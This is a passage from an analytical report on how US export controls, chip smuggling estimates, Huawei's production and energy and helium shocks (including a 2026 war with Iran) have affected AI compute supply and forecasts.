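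The H200 followed a similar course. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the chip to China. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* called it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. Beijing first told Chinese technology companies to pause purchases, then limited them to "special circumstances" such as university laboratories. In February 2026 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that the department had not yet approved any sales. By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, testified that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

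These episodes show that a control's effect can differ from what its legal text suggests. After July 2025, US law allowed more chips into China than arrived, and much of the remaining barrier was on the Chinese side. A forecaster who raised their estimate of China's future compute in December 2025 because of the H200 decision would have been wrong for at least seven months.

### The rule of November 2026

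When the United States began restricting chip shipments to China in 2022, it left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips elsewhere. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes that gap. The Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around them (BIS, 2026).

A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to receive covered chips if it will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), whereas a leading cluster has hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule can also apply to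 chips installed years ago if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because somebody might pass them on. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the trend since 2022 as a progressive tightening "in fits and starts". It is too early to see any effect of the rule on compute.

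### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things.

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power of chips legally owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips | About 8% |
| Computing power delivered since 2022, from customs and production data (Epoch AI) | About 10% |
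| Electrical power of AI data centres (Europe 2031) | 11.5% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 15% |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which uses estimated chip sales to work out who owns the chips. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, points out that measuring compute by its electricity use exaggerates China's share, since Chinese chips do less work per watt. Pilz and colleagues counted only the supercomputers they could find, and these may not be typical.

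An estimate of 8 to 10 per cent seems the most reasonable for the share of the world's AI computing power located in China. Epoch AI reports that China's share of legally owned chips has fallen over time. China's stock has therefore grown more slowly than the world's, though still quickly in absolute terms.

### Counting smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most uncertain part of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two approaches to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

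The first estimate of chip smuggling starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents. It depends mostly on the detection rate, which could plausibly be from 10 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI based the rate partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

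The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass that market. Its median is 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates. The resulting median is much closer to the higher estimate, even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower one, because averaging distributions with long upper tails raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, but the two estimates rely on some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published range.

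Other estimates look similar but are not independent. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure into 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on theirs.

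Trade statistics offer a check on estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Because this is only one route, a total of several hundred thousand smuggled H100-equivalents is quite plausible.

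Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appears to have imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than its data centres contain. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had denied that any chips were diverted. But a Democratic congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) said Huang agreed under oath in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

### Huawei's output

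Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its 2026 output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the ends of the estimates most favourable to Huawei, it would produce only 6 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

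The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out the 2026 figure by asking what memory each chip could use:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-stacked memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory made in China | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only about a sixth of the chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on this memory alone once the stockpile is gone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

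Yields, the proportion of chips that work, are harder to establish. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. The figure came from unnamed sources, and it is a poor guide to total output because many of the logic dies in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, came from TSMC through intermediaries. Huawei's chip designs are indirect evidence that yields are still a problem. The 910C contained two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. Huawei probably chose smaller dies because they are less likely to contain a defect.

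Losing access to TSMC seems to have reduced the performance of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100, and its total for 2026 implies a rating of about 0.8 for the older 910C. On this measure, the 950 performs more than a third worse than the 910C, although it has other advantages, such as support for shorter number formats.

### The gap between the best chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest Nvidia chip available in the United States with the fastest one it could legally sell to China. Under the rules in force in 2025, the B300 had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. After the US allowed H200 sales to China, the gap fell to 3.54 times, the same as it would have been under the 2022 rule. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57 times.

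The figure of 23.6 overstates how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. They could use Huawei's 910C instead of the H20, and it was only slightly weaker than the H200, which would put the gap at a little over four. The calculation also uses each chip's highest rating in any number format. The B300's comes from 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running finished models, so the gap in ordinary 16-bit training is smaller. The later figure of 3.54, however, assumes that Chinese companies can buy the H200, and Kessler's testimony shows that hardly any had.

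Developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and be harder to program. That would be more than a third of all the chips Huawei made in 2025. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

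### Training compute before and after 2022

If the controls had sharply cut China's compute, the effect should be visible in the training compute of its largest models. Epoch AI reported in January 2025 that the training compute of leading Chinese language models had roughly tripled each year since late 2021, compared with a fivefold annual increase elsewhere. Over three years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than four.

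However, the slowdown began about a year before the first chip controls, so the controls can't have started it, though they may well have prevented a later recovery. Chinese developers had been catching up from a low base until 2021, and growth often slows at the end of such a phase. China's government was also restraining its large technology companies that year.

Training compute can also be a poor guide to what a country's developers achieve. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model of December 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 was competitive with much more expensive models. The company used about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally between the first rule and the second, and made up for their slow links with better software. A chip shortage can encourage such efficiency, but a developer with more chips could use the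 same methods and still stay ahead.

### What would have happened without the controls

Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had brought in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. Around 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025, and about 12 million of them were Nvidia's. If China had continued to buy a fifth of Nvidia's output, it would have bought roughly 2.4 million. Applying the same share to all chips worldwide raises the estimate to 4 million, which is probably too high, since Google does not sell most of its chips.

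China actually had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, and about 1.9 million including the median estimate of smuggled chips. The larger total is between half and four fifths of what the two hypothetical figures suggest it would have had without the controls. For a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, this shortfall is equivalent to a delay of three to ten months. Without smuggling, the delay would have been nine to sixteen months.

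These numbers depend heavily on how much Chinese companies would have wanted to spend, and those companies invest far less in AI than their US rivals. The numbers also exclude the effects of restrictions on chip manufacturing. Without controls on tools, SMIC might have had extreme ultraviolet machines for years, and Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC, as it did until 2020.

Stockpiling makes the controls look weaker at first and stronger later. Huawei's supplies of Samsung memory came largely from purchases made before the December 2024 rule, and Epoch AI expects it to use them up in 2026, so a study of China's output in 2025 would have missed most of the rule's effect. Chinese factories also bought chipmaking tools ahead of the Dutch restrictions, and those machines will go on making chips for many years. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per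 cent in 2023 and 49 per cent in early 2024, partly because of this early buying and partly because customers elsewhere had postponed their orders.

Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. If Chinese customers had rented a tenth of those, the compute available to them would have increased by almost half. The controls therefore affected where Chinese developers' compute was located more than how much they could use.

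### Slower growth or faster substitution

Many supporters of the controls see China's falling share as proof that the controls work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Nvidia's Huang argues that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest in the policy, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

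There is good evidence that China is substituting domestic AI chips for foreign ones. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model of April 2026 for Huawei's chips and reportedly used them for some of the training, although Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei did not specify which stage. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that an earlier attempt by DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips delayed the model it was then developing.

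Some of China's progress in AI chips would have happened without US export controls. China had been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, and Huawei launched its first large AI chip in 2019. Beijing's own limits on Nvidia's H20 and H200 have since done as much to protect Huawei as the US controls have. But a guaranteed home market must have helped Huawei, and Chinese developers probably would not have put so much work into its unreliable software if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

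The two readings are compatible, because substitution can be fast and still replace only a small part of what was lost. If Nvidia sold a fifth of its 2026 output to China, Chinese buyers would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 is about a fifth of that, and smaller Chinese chip designers add far too little to fill the gap.

It is unclear whether the controls will hold China back in the 2030s. Del Sozzo and colleagues think that such technological gaps rarely last, and cite Britain's attempt to stop exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed completely. But a power loom is easier to copy than an extreme ultraviolet machine, which depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, so China will probably take longer to catch up than the comparison suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese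 developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. For forecasts to 2030, the slowdown caused by the controls matters more than China's switch to domestic chips.

### Which series broke

The world's production of AI compute continued to grow by about 2.5 times a year while the United States tightened, loosened and again tightened its controls. Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended in July 2025, just after the H20 ban, show why. H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, but other sales rose by almost as much, so revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1 per cent, to $33.8 billion. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China during the quarter but sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere.

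Nvidia did not find other buyers so quickly for most of the unsold H20s, because few customers outside China want a chip that was deliberately weakened. The loss of compute was small. On Epoch AI's figures, $4 billion of H20s amounts to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, while $4 billion of Blackwell chips amounts to around 250,000. Total compute sold could easily have risen even in a quarter when the ban cost Nvidia billions.

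CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute. Chips barred from export to one country can therefore be sold to other buyers. When factories are running at full capacity, a control on finished chips determines who gets them but has little effect on how many are made. The US government acknowledged this in its terms for the H200, which require exporters to show that sales to China will not reduce supply to American customers. If demand were weaker, the same control would reduce the number of chips made.

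Unlike controls on chips, controls on tools prevent factories from making chips at all. But ASML's machines are also scarce, and most of those it could not sell to China went to factories elsewhere. Even if the tool and memory controls had cut Huawei's output to a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, the missing compute would be about 3.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or around 15 per cent of Nvidia's production. The world's rate of production grows by that much in about two months.

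The November 2026 rule may affect more countries than earlier rules did. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers headquartered in countries such as Israel will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Their share of AI compute is small, but a rule that slowed chip designers or data centres in many countries at once would be more likely to noticeably affect the world total.

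Forecasters of world compute can therefore mostly ignore the controls so far, but forecasters of Chinese compute need to account for them and expect them to change often. There have been eight major changes in just over four years, so another within a year is close to certain. Its direction is much harder to predict, since three of the eight either loosened the rules or never took effect.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

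China has responded with controls on minerals whose supply it dominates. It began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. That October it announced wider rules, which would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths and applied special scrutiny to advanced chips. In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, it suspended those rules and the ban on gallium and germanium for a year.

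Prices rose sharply in response, with germanium roughly doubling in Europe between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Chip output does not appear to have fallen, judging from the totals. World chip sales grew by 19 per cent in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and AI chip production grew much faster. The most telling case is Taiwan, where TSMC's revenue grew by 30 per cent in dollars in 2024 even though China had stopped exporting germanium there.

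Chip makers use only small amounts of these minerals, so they can outbid most other buyers and keep large stocks at little cost. Gallium goes mainly into radio, power and optical chips, and ordinary silicon processors need very little of it. Traders also sent some Chinese material to the United States through third countries. A shortage of rare earths could do more damage over time, because chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets and protective coatings made with yttrium. In 2025, however, it was car makers who had to stop production lines for lack of magnets.

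China's mineral controls seem to have affected AI compute mainly through diplomacy, and no chip factory is known to have closed for lack of minerals. When the United States allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was needed to restart China's rare earth shipments, SemiAnalysis reports. In 2026 the Commerce Department held off on restricting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid a new dispute with Beijing, according to people familiar with the matter.

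## Energy and materials shocks, from the 2022 gas crisis to the closure of Hormuz

Chip factories need steady electricity and several rare gases. Since 2022, wars in Ukraine and the Persian Gulf have disrupted supplies of both without damaging any leading-edge chip factory. A forecaster can use these cases to judge how well the industry copes when an essential input becomes scarce or expensive.

### Ukrainian neon

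Most lithography machines print patterns with ultraviolet lasers, and the gas in those lasers is mostly neon. Large steelworks collect crude neon when they separate oxygen from air. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified it for the chip industry, and Reuters calculated in March 2022 that they had been making about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production after Russia invaded.

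Analysts feared that chip makers would run out of neon within months, and spot prices in China rose several-fold. But many companies had built up stocks and learned to use less neon after a scare in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. Suppliers in China and South Korea also increased their output. SK Hynix, which had depended on imports, was getting 40 per cent of its neon from Korean producers by the autumn of 2022.

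World chip sales grew by about 3 per cent in 2022, and TSMC's dollar revenue grew by a third. Memory makers did cut production late in the year, but because of weak demand for phones and PCs. Memory prices were collapsing at the time, whereas a shortage of neon would have pushed them up.

### The European gas crisis

Russia also cut its pipeline deliveries of natural gas to Europe. In August 2022 the benchmark European price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its level in early 2021. Germany prepared to ration gas, which worried the chip makers around Dresden, home to Europe's largest cluster of chip factories. Germany avoided rationing because Europe bought liquefied natural gas (LNG) from other countries, used less gas and had a mild winter.

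High gas prices shut other factories. The trade body Fertilizers Europe reported in August 2022 that producers had halted more than 70 per cent of Europe's ammonia capacity. Gas accounts for most of the cost of ammonia but very little of the cost of a chip. Infineon and STMicroelectronics, two of Europe's largest chip makers, increased their revenue that year by 29 and 26 per cent respectively.

Europe makes almost no AI chips, so Taiwan is a more relevant case. Taiwan imports nearly all its gas as LNG, and Asian LNG prices also reached records in 2022. The state-owned utility Taipower lost more than NT$200 billion (about $7 billion) selling electricity below cost, so the state bore much of the increase that TSMC would otherwise have paid.

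### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz to what it called hostile shipping. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and about a fifth of the world's oil, a fifth of its LNG and a third of its helium had passed through it.

In March, Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest LNG complex. They disabled production lines that could produce 12.8 million tonnes a year, about 17 per cent of Qatar's LNG exports, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026). The head of the state company QatarEnergy estimated that repairs would take three to five years.

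The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and extended it in June, when Iran briefly lifted its blockade. Within days, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the strait shut again in response to Israeli strikes in Lebanon, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). In July the US military reimposed its own blockade of Iranian ports, and it has since escorted merchant ships out of the Gulf. The war was still going on in early December. *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*, by Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, reports that the fighting over the strait was then at its most intense since the summer. Iran had hit at least 15 escorted ships in the second half of November.

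Estimates of traffic through the strait differ widely. In mid-November, ships with their tracking transponders on made about six transits a day, or about 7 per cent of the pre-war 85, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026). The advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran estimated that another 28 ships a day crossed with US help and their transponders off. Including them raises traffic to about 40 per cent of the pre-war level, close to the 35 per cent implied by the estimate of UKMTO, the British agency that monitors shipping there.

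Qatar was on course to export 3.3 million tonnes of LNG in November, about half its pre-war monthly volume. The damaged lines account for roughly a third of the loss, and the danger to shipping accounts for most of the rest. gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters in June that the undamaged lines could be back at full output within a month. Peace would therefore restore most of Qatar's exports quickly, but the rest would take years to return.

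The International Energy Agency expects world LNG supply to fall by 3 per cent in 2026, the largest drop on record, according to Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar’s Future* (2026). Before the war, the agency had expected supply to grow by about 7 per cent, with new plants elsewhere due to add a good deal, so the shortfall against that forecast is close to a tenth.

### Epoch AI's forecast of April 2026

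Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined what would happen to AI compute if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. The author claims no expertise in war, oil or gas, and does not consider a dramatic escalation.

Chip factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could face much higher electricity prices, because these countries generate 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas, and gas prices had risen by about 70 per cent in Europe and Asia. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, around 8 per cent of Taiwan's electricity. At the average industrial price of about 11 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would have cost some $3 billion. Epoch AI puts this at under 3 per cent of TSMC's revenue that year. Revenue was $90 billion, so the share was slightly over 3 per cent, which is still small.

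Epoch AI concludes that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production. TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit. Even if its margin were only 50 per cent and it passed none of the cost on, it would break even only when its power bill reached about 16 times the normal level. It could also charge more to Nvidia, whose gross margin is 70 to 75 per cent. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If power makes up 3.3 per cent of the suppliers' revenue, a tenfold rise in power prices would add about $3,000 to their costs, which Nvidia could pay out of its gross profit of $30,000.

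A price rise of that size seemed remote. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies had estimated that a one-year closure of Hormuz could raise European gas prices to almost four times their pre-war level, still below the 2022 peak.

Epoch AI rated the risk for each part of the supply chain, and how much each part matters to AI:

| Part of the supply chain | Threat | Risk from a long war | Importance |
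|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the US | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and Asia, outside the Gulf | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from Gulf states | Lost oil and gas revenue, caution | High | Medium to high |

US data centres got a low rating because American gas prices had hardly moved. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at capacity, so Europe and Asia couldn't import more of the surplus.

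### What happened to chip production

TSMC's results are the best test of the forecast for chip factories. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion, 41.2 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Revenue grew more slowly in 2025, before the war, at about 36 per cent. TSMC's quarterly profit also set a record for the sixth time in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

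TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips, rose by 22 per cent between the second and third quarters, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Revenue from phone chips, which a shortage of power or helium would probably have hit first, rose by 10 per cent over the same period, although the third quarter is usually strong for phones.

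TSMC's costs show little sign of strain either. A doubling of its power bill would have lowered its gross margin by about 3 percentage points. Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı* reports that the margin instead rose from 59.5 to 66.4 per cent in a year. It did fall by 1.3 points from the second quarter to the third, which TSMC attributed mainly to starting up its new 2-nanometre process.

Memory makers' profits are less informative about whether the helium shortage cut output. Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780 per cent higher than a year earlier. But AI had already made memory scarce, and scarcity can raise profits even when factories produce less, so a helium shortage that cut output slightly might have increased Samsung's profit. SK Hynix told Reuters that there was almost no chance of the shortage affecting it, according to Marketplace's *Can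 chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, but the company had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers.

Total compute also kept growing, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.6-fold in the year to November. That estimate is too rough to rule out a small loss of production, since losing 5 per cent from March onwards would have changed the figure by less than 0.1.

TSMC spent $40.64 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, so there is no sign that the war has delayed its next factories.

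Epoch AI was therefore right about chip factories, at least for the first nine months of the war. But gas prices never came near the level Epoch AI considered dangerous. In late November, gas cost about twice as much in Asia and Europe as before the war, according to Soha's *Qatar báo tin vui lớn đến cả thế giới*. Chip makers have withstood that increase, but the claim that they could survive a tenfold rise in power prices is still based only on calculation.

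### Taiwan's gas reserves

The calculation of TSMC's power bill assumes that electricity is available at some price. A physical shortage would be much more dangerous, because a factory can't run on half its normal power. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and keeps only about 11 days' supply of gas in storage.

Qatar had provided about a third of Taiwan's LNG, a loss Taiwan could have covered from storage for about a month. That was enough time to buy cargoes elsewhere, and the government said a "major" LNG producer had promised to meet its needs. Taiwan also turned on some of its coal-fired plants, 40 per cent of which normally stand idle, according to a Barron's article in Mint. Epoch AI expected the government to cut off other businesses before chip factories if it had to ration power.

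All these measures relied on open ports. Gas tankers from Australia and the United States and coal ships from Indonesia could still reach Taiwan. If a blockade stopped every tanker, Taiwan's gas would last 11 days, or somewhat longer with rationing, and TSMC could not bring in more by paying more for electricity.

### Helium

The helium shortage tested chip makers more severely than the gas shortage, because the world lost a larger share of its supply and they have no practical substitute. Factories use helium to cool wafers and to keep reactive gases away from them. Surya Iyer, the president of the US chip maker Polar Semiconductor, told CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* that 40 to 50 per cent of the machines in a factory use it. Neon could replace helium for cooling, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much.

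Taiwan was the most exposed of the major buyers. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Taiwan got nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. These figures cover other gases as well as helium. Qatari helium was cheap, and buyers had become more dependent on it even though earlier shortages had shown the risk.

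Helium is also hard to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269°C, in insulated containers that keep it cold for only six or seven weeks. The United States had a national reserve for decades but sold it in 2024. South Korea said in the spring that it had enough helium to last through June.

Asian buyers turned to the United States, the largest helium producer. The US share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4 per cent in 2025 to nearly 60 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單*, a Taiwanese news report. The share must have been higher after March, because the half-year includes two months before the war. Taiwan could still have faced a shortage, because its total purchases may have fallen. But CBS News reports that US helium exports have risen by 70 per cent since the war began, so the extra American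 supply was substantial.

Chip makers could outbid other buyers. They use between a fifth and a quarter of the world's helium, so the two thirds of supply that remained after the closure was about three times what they needed. Spot prices tripled, which matters little to a company like TSMC, but users with less money had to cut back. A laboratory at the University of Chicago, which uses helium in research on drugs for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, was offered half the helium it had used the year before and had to choose which machines to give up.

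*Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions as of the end of July, which doesn't rule out small, local ones. In early November a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any plant shutting down. Her account is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with TSMC's results. The helium shortage did affect Polar Semiconductor, where one of three suppliers began rationing deliveries, but the company still planned to double its production capacity.

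Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened. That may be too optimistic, because Qatar extracts helium from the same gas that it liquefies at Ras Laffan, so the damaged lines will reduce output for years. The company has not disclosed whether the missiles also hit its helium equipment. Still, most of the complex is intact, and even a partial recovery would ease the market considerably.

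Chip makers have meanwhile replaced one dependence with another. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, so an accident there would now be far more serious than before the war. Other governments may also keep supplies for their own industries, as China did with a temporary export ban (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). An industry that has already used up its alternative suppliers is less able to cope with another shock, even if the last one never reduced its output.

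### Data centres in Europe and Asia

An existing data centre has little reason to close when electricity becomes more expensive. Epoch AI cites an estimate that powering an H100 costs about $1,000 a year at US prices, while renting it out brings in over $15,000. If the price of power doubled, the extra cost would be at most about 7 per cent of the chip's revenue.

Higher costs could more easily stop a planned data centre, because cloud companies have thinner margins than chip makers and some of the newer ones have shaky finances. Epoch AI thought that a 10 to 20 per cent increase in total costs could be enough to stop some projects. Where electricity already costs twice as much as in the United States, a further doubling would take about 13 per cent of a chip's revenue, so gas prices at their November level could plausibly have stopped a few marginal projects in Europe and Asia.

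Such projects are hard to identify because a developer who drops a plan usually has several reasons, such as a missing grid connection or expensive credit. Investors also care about the price of power over many years, and they may not expect the war to last that long.

Cancellations would have had little effect on the world total in 2026, because other buyers would have taken the spare chips, as they did when export controls kept chips out of China. That would change if American sites ran out of power or grid connections for the extra chips.

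### Data centres and money in the Gulf

In the first weeks of the war, Iranian drones and missiles hit Oracle and Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf states. These weren't AI data centres, but the attacks on AWS disrupted its services. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. Its initial capacity is to be over 1 gigawatt, with an eventual goal of 5.

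The physical damage to AI compute was therefore small. The attacks probably matter more for future investment, because companies now know that a data centre in the Gulf can become a military target. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres. Energy is more expensive in the Emirates than in the United States, and the region has few local workers.

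The Gulf's more important contribution is money. The sovereign wealth funds of the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, and Gulf investments in AI reportedly total as much as $300 billion. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East. Epoch AI rated the risk to this funding as high, because the war cut the oil and gas revenue that finances the funds and could make their managers more cautious.

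Later events affected the Gulf states differently. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have pipelines that bypass the strait, and in March both said they didn't plan to change their investment strategies. By late November, Gulf crude oil exports were back at their pre-war level by some measures, according to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a daily round-up of press reports. Qatar has no alternative route for its LNG, and the damage at Ras Laffan alone will cost it about $20 billion a year. Bahrain's economy was on course to shrink by 11.3 per cent in 2026. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, have also attacked Saudi Arabia, hitting the Riyadh headquarters of its sovereign wealth fund twice in November.

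This evidence doesn't establish whether Gulf funds are putting less money into AI, which is the least certain part of the forecast. Funds commit money years in advance, and a fund short of oil revenue can sell other assets to keep its stake in AI.

A complete withdrawal of Gulf investment would have a limited effect on the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI puts that investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion. If the industry lost $50 billion out of $1 trillion and its compute fell in proportion, compute would be 5 per cent below trend. Production that grows 2.5-fold a year would make up that difference in about three weeks. The loss could be far more serious for a developer that had been counting on the money.

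### Losing an input and losing the factories

The chip industry coped with the loss of Ukrainian neon, Russian gas and Qatari helium for much the same reasons. Each input made up a small part of the cost of a chip, so chip makers could afford to pay several times the usual price. Other countries also produced each input, and ships could carry it to the factories, so paying more secured additional supply.

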